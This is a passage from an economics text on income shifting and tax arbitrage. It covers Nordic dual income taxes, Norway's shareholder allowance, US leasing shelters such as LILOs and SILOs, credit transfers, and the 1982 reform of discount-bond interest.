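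An adult child was a much better choice of passive shareholder. The rule excluded spouses and under-age children from the passive group but not adult children, so the dividends stayed in the family and also served as a tax-free gift. Thoresen and Alstadsæter also mention illegal arrangements, which count as evasion, such as nominal shareholders who handed most of their dividends back.

Owners who kept their shares could instead reduce the income that the formula counted as labour income. Every extra NOK 100,000 of business assets moved NOK 11,000 a year from labour income to capital income, and Alstadsæter concluded in 2003 that the split model led the self-employed to over-invest in such assets. Employers could also deduct part of their wage bill from the labour portion. Parliament raised this deduction from 12 to 20 percent of wages within a few years, one of several changes in owners'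 favour.

According to Sørensen, the share of corporations subject to the split model fell from 55 percent in 1992 to 32 percent in 2000. In the late 1990s, almost 80 percent of the shareholders still covered had negative labour income for tax purposes. If the proportion was the same for corporations, the split model produced taxable labour income in fewer than one corporation in ten.

Sørensen blames both the looser rules and the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, which widened from 28.1 to 36.7 percentage points between 1992 and 2003. The looser rules seem the better explanation for the 1990s, because the top personal rate on wages barely changed between 1993 (49.5 percent) and 1999 (49.3 percent). It rose to 55.3 percent only in 2000, when many owners had already left.

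Thoresen and Alstadsæter linked Norway's shareholder register to tax returns, which let them distinguish people who had given up a business for a job from people who had become employees of a company they partly owned. They followed 105,682 owners who were self-employed or in a company under the split model in the mid-1990s. By 2001–03, 5,757 of them worked in a company outside the split model. Their figures imply that about 22 percent of those who started with a company moved, but only about 4 percent of the self-employed, who first had to bear the cost of setting up a company.

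Average post-tax income, adjusted for general wage growth, rose by 31 percent for those who moved and 15 percent for those who stayed. The movers' dividends more than tripled, from about NOK 51,000 to NOK 185,000 a year, while their other income fell, which is consistent with wages being relabelled as dividends.

The movers had earned more to begin with, so the raw difference may partly reflect better businesses. Thoresen and Alstadsæter tried to correct for this by using the owners' initial circumstances to predict who would move. Their estimates of the income gain from moving ranged from about 33 to 186 percent, and most versions failed a statistical test of the method. At 1999 rates, leaving the split model could raise what an owner kept from a given profit by about half at most, so the higher estimates must include something besides tax. The evidence that owners moved to save tax is good,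 but the size of their gain is uncertain.

Alstadsæter and Wangen reached a similar conclusion in *Corporations' choice of tax regime when transition costs are small* (2008), using ten years of data on all of Norway's non-financial corporations. Companies changed regime to reduce tax, but those founded before the 1992 reform behaved very differently from those founded after it. Habit or a wish to keep control probably kept some owners of the older companies from switching.

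### Finland and Sweden

Finland's 1993 reform set a flat rate of 25 percent on capital income and left the top rate on earnings at about 63 percent. Its version of the split applied to dividends from any company not listed on the stock exchange, so owners could not avoid it by finding a passive shareholder. Dividends up to 15 percent of the company's net worth counted as capital income, and any excess counted as labour income.

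Owners therefore had a reason to build up their companies' net worth. If an owner left another 100,000 Finnish marks in the company, up to 15,000 marks of dividends a year were taxed at 25 percent instead of 63 percent, saving up to 5,700 marks. The tax saving alone gave a yearly return of up to 5.7 percent on the money left in the company.

*How Successful Is the Dual Income Tax?* (Pirttilä and Selin 2006) compares taxpayers' incomes in 1992 and 1995, before and after Finland's dual income tax reform. The reform is useful to study because Finland did not change the rate schedule for wages at the same time. Pirttilä and Selin had no company accounts and could not observe income shifting directly, so they compared the self-employed with employees, who have much less freedom to relabel their pay as capital income. Overall taxable income rose slightly in response to the reform, but income shifting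 by the self-employed probably offset part of the increase. By 2002 the top 1 percent of Finnish earners received more income from capital than from work, though income shifting may not explain all of that.

Until 2005 Finland gave shareholders full credit for corporation tax, but EU law forced it to abandon this system. Dividends above the capital limit, which was by then 9 percent of net assets, became subject to both corporation tax and personal tax on 70 percent of their value. The change made salaries more attractive to owners of companies with few assets, but made little difference to many owners of companies with large assets.

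*Business Owners and Income-Shifting between Tax Bases* (Harju and Matikka, 2014) uses tax records from 2002 to 2008 for executives who owned at least half of a company, alone or with their family. It compares each owner's chosen mix of salary and dividends with the mix that would have minimised their tax, before and after the Finnish reform. Owners moved towards the tax-minimising mix but not all the way, and how far they moved depended on how much tax was at stake. This suggests that shifting has costs, even though Finnish law puts few limits on the choice. The reform did not affect the advantage of large net assets, because dividends within the limit and below €90,000 still bore only the 26 percent corporation tax.

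Sweden's 3:12 rules, also introduced in the early 1990s, give each active owner an allowance of dividends and gains taxed at a low rate, and treat some of the income above it as pay. *Are Closely-Held Firms Tax Shelters?* (Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle, 2013) cites research finding that Swedish owner-managers' dividends responded more to tax changes than their wages did.

The Swedish parliament adopted a simpler version of the rules in November 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Perman Borg explains in *Changed tax rules for owners of closely held companies* that a single method of calculating the allowance replaces two older ones. The allowance starts with a basic amount, SEK 322,400 for 2026, which a company's shareholders divide among themselves. According to CMS's *New rules on closely held companies*, Sweden taxes dividends within the allowance at 20 percent, and owners can add a second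 amount based on the salaries the company pays.

The basic allowance does not depend on how much capital the owner has invested. A consultant who has invested very little can take SEK 322,400 a year at 20 percent, paying SEK 64,480 in personal tax, even if the whole amount is a reward for work. Sweden in effect lets owners convert wages into capital income up to a fixed limit. Owners will first use the new method on forms due in spring 2027, as Lejerdal and Warglo note in *New 3:12 Rules Enter into Force on 1 January 2026*, so evidence on how they respond will not be available for some time.

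### Taxing dividends above a normal return

Norway went further than either neighbour. In 2002 the government appointed a committee under a former finance minister, Arne Skauge, to fix or replace the split model. The committee rejected a return to one progressive rate schedule for all income because it did not want to raise the corporate rate, and a personal rate far above the corporate rate would encourage owners to keep profits in their companies. It also considered taxing all dividends and share gains a second time, but thought this would distort investment in small companies that cannot sell shares abroad.

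The committee proposed taxing only the part of a shareholder's return above a normal rate of interest. Since 2006 shareholders have paid no personal tax on returns up to an allowance, which equals the purchase price of their shares multiplied by a government bond rate. They can carry any unused allowance forward. Dividends and gains above the allowance were originally taxed at 28 percent.

A company that distributed NOK 100 of profit above the allowance paid NOK 28 in corporation tax, and the owner paid 28 percent of the remaining NOK 72, for a combined rate of 48.2 percent. Parliament also lowered the top personal rate on wages to 47.8 percent, which further narrowed the gap between the taxes on wages and dividends. Wages were still subject to payroll tax, so dividends remained slightly more favorable. On NOK 100,000 of profit, the owner kept about NOK 45,700 if it was taken as salary and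 NOK 51,800 if it was taken as a dividend. The difference of NOK 6,100 was less than a quarter of what it had been in 1999, and it no longer depended on who held the other shares.

Sørensen uses an example to explain why the allowance limits the damage to investment. An owner puts NOK 1,000 into a company when the after-tax interest rate is 5 percent, and the company also earns 5 percent after corporation tax. In the first year it makes NOK 50, pays a dividend of NOK 30 and keeps NOK 20. The allowance is NOK 50, so the dividend is tax-free and the unused NOK 20 of allowance raises the tax cost of the shares to NOK 1,020. In the second year the company makes NOK 51 and the owner sells the shares for NOK 1,071. The second year's allowance is also NOK 51, so the taxable gain is 1,071 − 1,020 − 51 = 0. A 28 percent tax on the full return would have reduced it from 5 to 3.6 percent, so the owner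 would have done better to buy bonds.

The result does not depend on the length of the investment. Suppose an investor buys a share for *A* and holds it for *s* years, with an after-tax interest rate of *i*. If dividends use up the allowance each year, the investor deducts *iA* annually and *A* at the sale. The present value of these deductions is

*iA*/(1 + *i*) + … + *iA*/(1 + *i*)<sup>*s*</sup> + *A*/(1 + *i*)<sup>*s*</sup> = *A*.

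The investor is therefore in the same position as someone who deducts the whole price of the share at once and then pays tax on everything it brings in. In effect, the state pays 28 percent of the price and takes 28 percent of the proceeds. The tax doesn't change the ranking of investments. A venture worth NOK 100 more than it costs is worth NOK 72 more after tax, and one that loses money before tax still loses money after it.

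The allowance also in effect charges interest on postponed tax, much as Auerbach's formula does. Suppose shares with a tax cost of NOK 1,000 are worth NOK 1,500, so the tax on a sale would be NOK 140. If the owner waits a year and the price rises by 5 percent to NOK 1,575, the tax cost rises to NOK 1,050 and the tax to NOK 147. The extra NOK 7 equals a year's interest at 5 percent on the postponed NOK 140.

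Neutrality under uncertainty requires full relief for losses, including when a share earns less than the allowance. The law did not give full relief, because owners could not transfer allowances between shares and lost any unused allowance when they sold. Economists also disagree about how much the allowance helps small companies raise money. The Norwegian Government's *Taxation of shareholder income and the cost of capital* cites work by Lindhe and Södersten, who argue that the allowance may not lower the return that investors in such companies require.

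### Dividends before the reform

The government announced the tax in March 2004, 21 months before it took effect. Norwegian owners had recently timed their dividends around a temporary 11 percent dividend tax that ended in December 2001. One owner took NOK 148 million in dividends in 2000, nothing in 2001 and NOK 871 million in 2002. Across all households, dividends rose from NOK 42.3 billion in 2002 to NOK 99.6 billion in 2005, the last year before the new tax.

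Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle followed 44,905 unlisted companies that existed in every year from 1999 to 2011. The median company had two employees and two owners. More than half of the companies paid a dividend in 2005, but fewer than a fifth did in 2006. In 2005, nearly half of the companies that had personal owners and were able to pay a dividend paid about as much as the law allowed.

Many owners then put the money back. The owner of a company with NOK 1 million of accumulated profits, for example, could take them as a tax-free dividend in 2005 and reinvest them as new share capital, which the company could later return without tax. Profits left in the company would have faced a future tax of up to NOK 280,000. Owners' direct investments in their companies roughly tripled in 2004 and 2005, while total equity hardly changed. The Norwegian rush is a clear example of a change in the timing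 of transactions, which Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, ranks as the response most sensitive to tax, followed by relabelling income and then by real decisions such as how much to work or invest.

Owners also prepared for the years ahead by setting up about 16,000 holding companies, mostly in the last months of 2005. Companies could receive dividends from other companies tax-free, and a transition rule let owners move their shares into a new holding company without paying tax on the gain. *Social Networks and Tax Avoidance*, by the same three economists, reports that over 8 percent of Norwegian shareholders used these shelters.

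### Profits kept in the company

*The 2006 Tax Reform*, the Norwegian government's evaluation, concluded that the reform seemed to have solved the problem of income shifting. This is plausible because the gain from taking dividends instead of wages had become much smaller, but companies also began to retain far more of their profits. Alstadsæter and colleagues found that in 2003 each extra krone of profit was associated with an increase of 0.41 kroner in retained earnings and 0.39 kroner in dividends. In 2006 the figures were 0.98 and 0.03, and by 2011 the figure for dividends had recovered only to 0.10.

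Some of the initial fall occurred because companies that had paid out all their past profits in 2005 had little left to distribute. But many companies stopped paying even the dividends that the allowance made tax-free. The Research Council of Norway reports that unused allowances grew from about NOK 5 billion in 2006 to more than NOK 11 billion in 2007.

Retaining profits does not by itself save tax under this system. Suppose a company has NOK 100 left after corporation tax, all of it above the allowance, and money earns 5 percent after tax both inside and outside the company. If the owner takes the dividend now, NOK 72 remains after dividend tax and grows to NOK 117 in ten years. If the company keeps the NOK 100 for those ten years, the money grows to NOK 163, and the owner again has NOK 117 after dividend tax.

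A holding company improved on this, because it could invest in shares and pay no tax on the return. If shares earned 7 percent, the owner would end up with NOK 142 by leaving the money in the holding company for ten years, compared with NOK 135 by taking the dividend first and buying the same shares personally. The owner could also wait for a future government to repeal the dividend tax, which was a reasonable hope because Norway had repealed one in 2002.

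The company can also buy things for the owner. Suppose a boat costs NOK 100,000 before value added tax and NOK 125,000 with it. Before 2006, an owner buying it personally needed a dividend of NOK 125,000. With a 28 percent tax on the dividend, the owner needs NOK 173,600. A company that treats the boat as business equipment reclaims the value added tax, so it pays NOK 100,000, and it also deducts the depreciation.

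Alstadsæter and colleagues looked for signs that companies were paying for their owners' consumption. They compared companies with personal owners to companies owned entirely by other companies, which could still receive dividends tax-free. After the reform, the personally owned companies had lower profits, revenue and operating costs relative to the others, but their total assets grew faster. The extra growth was in financial investments and in durable goods, including machinery, ships, planes and cars. Among the personally owned companies, those that had paid the largest possible dividends in 2004 or 2005 differed from the rest in much the same way. They concluded that closely held companies served partly as tax shelters, holding their owners' private savings and paying for some of their consumption.

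The two groups had followed similar paths before the reform, which supports this reading. But owners had chosen how to hold their shares and how much to pay out, and the data do not show who used the boats and cars. Lower profits could also mean that the dividend tax discouraged business activity, and so that the allowance made the tax less neutral than Sørensen's theory predicts. The tax authorities provided some direct evidence in 2013, when they reported finding NOK 90 million of evasion over two years by owners who ran luxury boats at their companies' expense. They named the dividend tax as a possible reason.

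Retained profits alone are therefore a poor measure of how much avoidance survived. Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, argues that researchers should judge a tax change by the present value of revenue from all taxes. By that measure, the Norwegian state loses little when a company holds savings and eventually pays them out as dividends, but it loses both dividend tax and value added tax when the company buys a boat for its owner. Most of the gain from calling wages dividends disappeared in 2006, and the incentive to consume through the company became stronger. Cutting the dividend tax would weaken that incentive but also widen the gap between the tax rates on dividends and wages again.

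## Leasing to bodies that pay no tax

Norwegian owners turned wages into dividends inside their own companies, but arbitrage across taxpayers needs a second party with a different tax rate. The difference is widest when that party pays no tax. A city that buys trains can't use the depreciation deductions because it has no taxable income, but a bank can. If the bank buys the trains from the city and leases them back, the city keeps running them and the two can share the tax the bank saves.

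### One lease in numbers

Suppose a city's new trains cost $100 million, last ten years and lose $10 million in value each year. The interest rate is 10 percent. A bank with a 35 percent tax rate buys the trains and leases them to the city for their whole life. The rent covers each year's loss of value plus interest on what the trains are still worth, so it starts at $20 million and falls by $1 million a year. The city invests the $100 million at 10 percent, which is exactly enough to pay the rent. The city owes no tax on the interest, so it is as well off as if it had kept the trains.

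If the bank has to deduct $10 million a year, the amount of value the trains lose each year, it gains nothing either. Its taxable income is then 10 percent of the trains' remaining value, the same as on a loan.

If the law lets the bank deduct the whole price over five years, at $20 million a year, the bank pays $3.5 million less tax in each of the first five years than under the slower schedule, and $3.5 million more in each of the last five. Total tax is unchanged, but at the bank's after-tax interest rate of 6.5 percent the delay is worth $3.93 million. The bank can pass on part of this to the city as a fee or a lower rent.

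In general, the joint gain from leasing to an untaxed city is *t*(*D* − *E*), where *t* is the bank's tax rate, *D* is the present value of its depreciation deductions and *E* is the present value of the asset's true loss of value, both at the bank's after-tax interest rate. If tax depreciation matches that true loss, *D* equals *E* and the gain is zero, as Samuelson's theorem implies. The gain also disappears if both parties face the same tax rate. If neither paid tax, the deductions would save nothing. If the city were taxed at 35 percent like the bank, it could take the five-year deductions itself, so selling the trains would only move the deductions from one return to another.

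### Deducting the whole price at once

E. Cary Brown showed in 1948 that letting a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately is equivalent to exempting the investment's return from tax. Suppose a company taxed at 35 percent spends $100 on a project that pays $110 a year later. The deduction saves $35 in tax, so the company puts in only $65 of its own money. It pays tax on the full $110 and keeps $71.50, a return of 10 percent on its $65, which is what it would earn without a tax. In effect the state has paid 35 percent of the cost and taken the same share of the proceeds, as under Norway's shareholder allowance. The equivalence holds only if the company has enough other income to use the deduction immediately and its tax rate stays the same.

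Deductible debt turns this exemption into a subsidy. If the company borrows the $65 at 10 percent, it repays $71.50 and saves $2.28 of tax by deducting the interest. That saving is its profit on a project that only broke even before tax. A project returning 8 percent, less than the loan's interest rate, still makes a profit of $0.98 after tax. The company gains from any project that returns more than 6.5 percent.

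With an immediate deduction, the gain on the city's trains would rise from $3.93 million to $9.84 million. Usually, the tax a lender pays on interest offsets the borrower's deduction. Here the bank can borrow the price of the trains while the city lends out the same amount and pays no tax on the interest.

### Congress opens the market and closes it again

Congress briefly let companies sell their tax benefits openly. A 1981 tax act sped up depreciation and increased investment credits, which are subtracted directly from a tax bill, but companies without profits could not use these benefits. The act's safe-harbour leasing rules required the tax authority to treat a qualifying deal as a lease even if its only purpose was to transfer tax benefits.

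Riley's *Safe Harbor Leasing, 1981 and 1982* gives an example. An unprofitable company buys $10 million of equipment, sells it to a profitable company for $3 million in cash and a $7 million note, and leases it back. The rent equals the payments on the note, so in effect only the $3 million changes hands. When the lease ends, the unprofitable company buys the equipment back for $1. Companies leased more than $37 billion of property under the safe-harbour rules in 1981 and 1982.

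The Treasury and the Joint Committee on Taxation expected the yearly revenue loss to grow from $3.2 billion in 1982 to about $9.5 billion in 1986, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (1982). Some profitable companies bought enough tax benefits to eliminate their corporate tax. Congress restricted the leases in 1982 and ended them for most property after 1983. In *Tax Policy and Equipment Leasing after TEFRA*, Warren and Auerbach (1983) argued that the restrictions had not fixed the defects, and that the "finance leases" meant to replace the earlier leases might be nearly as valuable to some taxpayers.

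Cities and colleges could use ordinary sale-leasebacks, which faster depreciation had made more attractive. Oakland sold and leased back its museum in a $22 million deal, and Bennington College was arranging to do the same with its campus. Richardson (1983), in *Trends in Municipal Leasing*, pointed out that a loss-making company using safe-harbour leasing might later become profitable and return some of the money to the Treasury in tax, but a city never would.

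In 1984 Congress slowed the depreciation of property leased to tax-exempt bodies. Under the Pickle rule, named after Representative J. J. Pickle, the owner must deduct the cost in equal yearly amounts over the property's official life or 125 percent of the lease term, whichever is longer. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Reform the Tax Treatment of Leasing Transactions with Tax-Indifferent Parties* explains that the percentage was chosen because a lessor generally counts as the owner only if the lease covers no more than 80 percent of the property's useful life, and 125 percent of 80 percent is the whole life. If trains that last ten years are leased for eight, the bank must spread its deductions over ten years, which removes the gain in the example.

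The Pickle rule fixed the problem for only one category of property. It corrected the timing of deductions, so the authorities did not have to judge why the parties had signed a lease. But Congress exempted some high-technology equipment and left genuine service contracts outside the rule. Pressure for more exceptions began at once, with a Senate hearing in September 1984 on a bill to exempt prisons.

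### Rent in place of depreciation

The Pickle rule applied to depreciation but not to rent. In a lease-in lease-out deal, or LILO, a company took a long lease on a city's property and immediately leased it back for a shorter period. The company deducted its rent, and Project Finance's *LILOS come under attack on audit* describes how these deductions could come even faster than the depreciation they replaced.

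*Rev. Rul. 99-14* (1999), a ruling by the IRS, the American tax authority, describes a typical case. A company leases property worth $100 million from a foreign city for 34 years and leases it back to the city for 20. The company prepays $89 million of rent, borrowing $60 million from two banks and supplying $29 million itself. The city deposits $60 million with affiliates of the same banks to pay its own rent, which exactly matches the company's loan payments, so the money goes in a circle. The city puts another $15 million into safe bonds to fund an option to end the deal after 20 years, and keeps the remaining $14 million.

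The company deducts the $89 million over the first six years. At a 35 percent tax rate, the deductions save it about $5.2 million a year, or $31 million in all, which is more than the $29 million it supplied. The rent it receives is taxable, but in the early years its interest deductions offset much of it.

American leases to foreign bodies grew from $3 billion in 1994 to $20 billion in 1998, by one industry estimate quoted in Shvedov's *Tax Implications of SILOs, QTEs, and Other Leasing Transactions with Tax-Exempt Entities*. In March 1999 the IRS ruled that deals like the one in its example had no significant economic effect beyond their tax benefits, and disallowed the deductions. The Treasury Department (1999) blamed a tax rule that mischaracterized prepaid rent. New regulations the same year changed that rule to treat the prepayment as a loan, so a company could no longer deduct it early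 as rent. The IRS ruling had left the rule in place, and companies could contest the ruling in court.

Together they largely ended LILOs, but a bank could still use depreciation deductions that a city could not. Promoters exploited this difference again with the sale-in lease-out deal, or SILO. The investor either bought the property or leased it for longer than its useful life. Such a lease counted as a purchase for federal tax and avoided restrictions on selling public property. Like a LILO, a SILO included loans, money set aside for rent and an option for the city to buy the property back.

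The investor was claiming depreciation again, so the Pickle rule was again an obstacle. Promoters shortened the leaseback and added a service contract to follow it. If the city did not buy the property back, it had to find an operator to run the property under the contract. The contract protected the investor much as a longer lease would have, but arguably did not count towards the lease term. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, exempt bodies admitted in internal correspondence that the contracts existed for tax reasons and that they had always expected to buy the property back.

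| Deal | What the investor deducted | What it kept from earlier deals | What was new | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-harbour lease, 1981 | Depreciation (and claimed credits) | The traditional sale and leaseback | A guarantee of lease treatment | Congress ended most of them after 1983 |
| Municipal sale-leaseback, early 1980s | Depreciation | The sale and leaseback | Wider use by bodies that never pay tax | Congress slowed depreciation in 1984 |
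| LILO, 1990s | Prepaid rent | The exempt user and payments that cancel out | A lease in place of the sale | The 1999 regulations treated prepaid rent as a loan |
| SILO, to 2004 | Depreciation | The LILO's circular loans and buy-back option | A service contract after a shorter lease | Congress counted the contract and limited losses in 2004 |

Leasing computers, telephone systems and medical equipment was another way around the Pickle rule, because owners could deduct the cost of this equipment over five years. As transit systems became more computerized, more of their property qualified. In December 2002 New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority closed a $506 million deal on its fare-collection equipment.

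Nobody knows how large the whole business was. Shvedov reports estimates ranging from the leasing industry's $15 billion a year to a Treasury official's figure of about $190 billion. The Federal Transit Administration listed 97 leases it had reviewed since 1988, covering $17.1 billion of property. The agency had also encouraged the deals. Its 2000 guidance listed LILOs as a way to fund public transport, a year after the IRS had ruled against them.

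### The 2004 statute and the courts

In October 2004 Congress changed the law to count service contracts as part of the lease term. It also barred investors from deducting more than a lease's income in any year, unless the lease met certain conditions, though they could carry the excess forward. The official estimate was that the changes would raise $26.6 billion over ten years.

The limit on losses works best when the bank borrows the money. Suppose the bank in the example borrows the full $100 million and repays $10 million a year. With five-year depreciation, it would report a loss of $10 million in each of the first five years and a profit of $10 million in each of the last five. Under the limit, the bank would have to carry the losses forward to offset the later profits, so it would gain nothing. But a bank that uses its own money has few losses, and would still keep $3.60 million of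 the original $3.93 million gain. Counting the service contract works in both cases, because it lengthens the period over which the bank must take its deductions.

The statute also affected taxpayers who had done no such deal. According to Laffie, in *SILO legislation*, accountants told Congress in March 2005 that a cross-reference in the statute left partnerships with exempt partners unsure whether they could deduct ordinary losses. The Joint Committee on Taxation had described a broader alternative that would bring official depreciation periods closer to the economic life of property. This would have fixed the problem more completely, but it would also have reduced an investment incentive that Congress deliberately gave taxable companies.

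Deals from before March 2004 went to court. Wells Fargo had claimed $115 million of deductions for 2002 from 26 SILOs. In 2010 the trial judge called the deals a "purchase of tax benefits for a fee" (quoted in Streetsblog San Francisco's *Bailout Beneficiary Wells Fargo Loses Transit Tax Shelter Lawsuit*, 2010), and the appeal court agreed (Federal Circuit, *Wells Fargo v. US*). The energy company Exelon lost a similar dispute over power plants, in which the IRS had claimed $431 million of additional tax for 1999. Justia's *Exelon Corp. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2018) summarizes the final appeal.

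In a case about the insurer John Hancock, covered in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Denies Insurance Company's Deductions From LILO and SILO Transactions*, the court held that the IRS had failed to prove that the test deals lacked economic substance, but it still denied the LILO deductions because the deals resembled loans more than leases. The IRS had also argued in *Rev. Rul. 2002-69* (2002) that a LILO might give the company only a future interest in the property and therefore no current deduction.

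### Who kept the saving

The person who claims a tax benefit does not necessarily keep it. *Implications of Implicit Taxes* (Weisbach 1999) gives the example of a taxable bond that sells for $100 and a tax-exempt one that sells for $120. The buyer of the exempt bond pays no tax on the interest but pays the issuing city $20 more for the bond. That $20 is an implicit tax that goes to the city instead of the Treasury.

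In their 1992 textbook *Taxes and Business Strategy*, Myron Scholes and Mark Wolfson combined implicit taxes with the idea of clienteles, groups of investors whose tax rates make them the natural owners of particular assets. Suppose taxable bonds yield 10 percent and equally safe tax-exempt bonds, issued by cities, yield 7 percent. An investor taxed at 35 percent keeps 6.5 percent from the taxable bond and prefers the exempt one, while an investor taxed at 20 percent keeps 8 percent and prefers the taxable one. If high-rate investors are willing to buy every exempt bond, competition can push the exempt yield down to 6.5 percent, and the cities get the whole benefit of the exemption. If cities must also attract investors taxed at 20 percent, they have to offer 8 percent, and the high-rate investors keep the difference between that and 6.5 percent.

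The same reasoning applies to leases. If enough banks with a 35 percent rate competed for the trains, the city could collect the full $3.93 million. If the city's best alternative buyer had a 20 percent rate, that buyer could afford to pay only $2.55 million for the tax benefit. A bank could then win the deal by paying slightly more, and keep up to $1.38 million. (These figures ignore any tax effect of the payment itself.)

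The Treasury estimated that companies that sold tax benefits through safe-harbour leases in 1981 received 84.5 percent of the benefits' value. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that sellers received 76.5 percent, buyers 21.5 percent, and lawyers and other intermediaries 2 percent.

Exempt bodies seem to have fared worse in the later deals, though the evidence is incomplete. Promoters offered them upfront payments of 3 to 4 percent of the property's value, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, while Shvedov gives a usual range of 4 to 8 percent. In one 2002 deal, New York's transit authority received $104 million for leasing subway cars worth $1.18 billion. The arrangers took $23 million, almost 2 percent of the property's value, whereas intermediaries in the safe-harbour leases had received about 0.7 percent. The investors' share of the New York deal can't be calculated because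 nobody has published its schedule of deductions and rents.

The higher fees may reflect legal risk. A safe-harbour lease was a standard deal with guaranteed tax treatment, while a SILO needed specialists to make a circular flow of money resemble ownership. Investors eventually bore much of that risk, because their deductions failed in court but nobody asked the transit agencies to return their cash (Law Journal Newsletters, 2010).

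Some scholars argued that implicit taxes would make shelters unprofitable without any new law, because investors would bid up the price of favoured assets until nothing was left to gain. Weisbach replied that prices have never adjusted that fully, and that many shelters, like Knetsch's annuity, were created by the parties and had no market price to bid up. LILOs were similar, because the city already owned the property and went on using it.

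Implicit taxes also create a problem for courts that test whether a deal would be profitable before tax. The test counts a bank's fee to a city as a cost but ignores the tax benefit the bank receives in return. Weisbach thought this was inconsistent. Under the same test, even borrowing to buy an ordinary municipal bond looks like a loss.

### Credits without a lease

Leasing was a poor way to deliver public money. Eight cities accounted for about three quarters of the leased property that the Federal Transit Administration reviewed, and much of the technological equipment in other deals was abroad. The Joint Committee on Taxation suggested in 2004 that direct spending might be more efficient. It also noted that letting exempt bodies sell tax benefits directly would help those with smaller assets, but that safe-harbour leasing had been expensive.

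The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 adopted both ideas for many clean-energy tax credits. Under direct payment, a city that builds a $10 million solar plant and qualifies for a 30 percent credit files a return and receives $3 million from the Treasury. The city needs no bank and can keep the whole credit, apart from the cost of claiming it. Taxable companies generally use a transfer instead, selling the credit for cash to an unrelated company. If a $3 million credit sells for 93 cents on the dollar, the seller receives $2.79 million and the buyer keeps $210,000. The law does not tax the seller on this payment or let the buyer deduct it, and the buyer cannot resell the credit.

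A transfer achieves much of what a safe-harbour lease did, without a nominal sale of the equipment. But it does not cover depreciation, so a city gets nothing from the depreciation on a solar plant it owns. The city may do better to buy power from a plant owned by a taxable company, which can claim both the credit and the depreciation deductions.

The tax act of July 2025 kept direct payment and transfers but reduced the credits available. Wind and solar projects that begin construction after July 4, 2026, qualify for the main electricity credits only if they are operating by the end of 2027. Energy storage, nuclear and geothermal projects can receive the full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, subject to new restrictions on foreign ownership and supplies. The act also bars companies from selling credits to certain foreign-linked buyers. Under the 2022 act, exempt bodies must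 meet domestic-content rules or qualify for an exception to receive direct payment of the main electricity credits for projects of at least one megawatt that begin construction after 2025.

The 2025 act also permanently restored immediate deductions for most business equipment, the treatment Cary Brown analysed. Property leased to exempt bodies generally does not qualify, because it is still subject to the slower depreciation that Congress imposed in 1984. Without that exclusion, leasing the city's $100 million of trains from a bank would give the city and the bank a joint gain of about $6.8 million, even at today's 21 percent corporate tax rate.

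## When repairing the tax base beats adding rules

Congress rewrote the leasing rules repeatedly between 1981 and 2004 because each rule covered one form of the deal and left banks free to claim early deductions through another. Congress fixed the problem with discount bonds mostly in one step, by correcting how the law measured interest. Stiglitz had used these bonds to illustrate how a tax can be avoided, and they are simple enough to show what a repair achieves.

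### Measuring interest correctly

At an interest rate of 14 percent, a ten-year zero-coupon bond that pays $1,000 at maturity sells for about $270. The other $730 is interest. Under rules dating from 1969, the issuer deducted an equal share of this interest, $73, every year. But a debt growing at 14 percent a year accrues much less interest at first than near the end.

| Year | Debt at start of year | True interest | Equal yearly deduction | Excess deduction |
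|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $270 | $38 | $73 | $35 |
| 4 | $400 | $56 | $73 | $17 |
| 7 | $592 | $83 | $73 | −$10 |
| 10 | $877 | $123 | $73 | −$50 |

Total deductions were the same either way, so the company gained only from the timing. At the 46 percent corporate tax rate of the time, taking them early was worth about $17 in present value, or 6 percent of the money raised.

The buyer had to report the same $73 a year as income. A buyer who also paid tax at 46 percent would have lost the $17 that the company gained, but a pension fund paid no tax and lost nothing. The deferral was therefore profitable only when combined with arbitrage across taxpayers.

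Longer bonds made the distortion much worse. The Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982* (1982), a report on the bill that changed the rule, gives the example of a 30-year bond at 15 percent. For each dollar borrowed, the company deducted $2.17 in the first year, although only 15 cents of interest had accrued. Over the bond's life, the deductions were worth $12.50 more in present value than those on an ordinary loan. At a 46 percent tax rate, that saved the company $5.75 in tax for every dollar borrowed, so it could profit by borrowing money it didn't need.

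The Treasury Department (1982) announced in May that it would ask Congress to change the formula, and the new rule applied to bonds issued after July 1. The interest for each year is now *rP*, where *r* is the bond's yield when issued and *P* is the debt at the start of the year, including accrued but unpaid interest. For the ten-year bond, the first year's interest is $38 for both issuer and buyer. The Committee expected the change to raise $115 million in fiscal 1983 and $661 million in 1987.

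The same act repaired a related mismatch. The owner of a bond could detach the interest coupons and sell only the right to the final repayment. In the Committee's example, a dealer buys a new $100,000 government bond, sells the right to the final repayment for $8,000, and claims a $92,000 loss, as if the coupons had cost nothing. Congress eliminated the loss by requiring owners to divide the bond's cost among the pieces according to their market values. It also taxed each piece as a discount bond. The Committee compared the trade to the straddles Congress had dealt with a year earlier.

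### What happened after 1982

Zero-coupon debt became more popular after it lost its tax advantage. Land explains in *Contingent Payments and the Time Value of Money* that buyers like it mainly because they don't have to reinvest interest payments. Coupon stripping also continued after the change, and the Treasury started a programme for it in 1985. Banning these bonds would also have stopped the avoidance, but investors would have lost a useful product.

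The repair was narrow, however, because it locks in the yield when the bond is issued and ignores later changes in market price. Suppose an investor buys the ten-year bond for $269.70 and interest rates fall to 10 percent a year later. The bond is now worth $424.10, but the investor has been taxed on only $37.80 of interest. The other $116.60 of gain goes untaxed until the investor sells. If rates rise instead, the investor can sell at once and claim the loss.

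Debts with uncertain payments were harder to deal with. In Land's example, a company that normally borrows at 9 percent issues a note whose final repayment depends on the price of gold. The note pays 4 percent interest because lenders expect to earn about 5 percent from a rise in the gold price. Draft regulations in 1986 assumed an uncertain payment would be zero until its amount was known, so they treated the yearly 4 percent as repayment of the loan. Until the note matured, the lender would have had no taxable income from it and the company would have had no deductions.

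General Motors' finance company withdrew a planned issue of notes linked to Treasury bonds after the draft appeared. The government published two more drafts before completing the regulations in 1996. Land thinks the final version settled most of the dispute about debt, but not the dispute about swaps with uncertain payments. In 2010, the New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Ambiguities and Uncertainties in the Original Issue Discount Regulations* listed further problems, including some with contingent debt.

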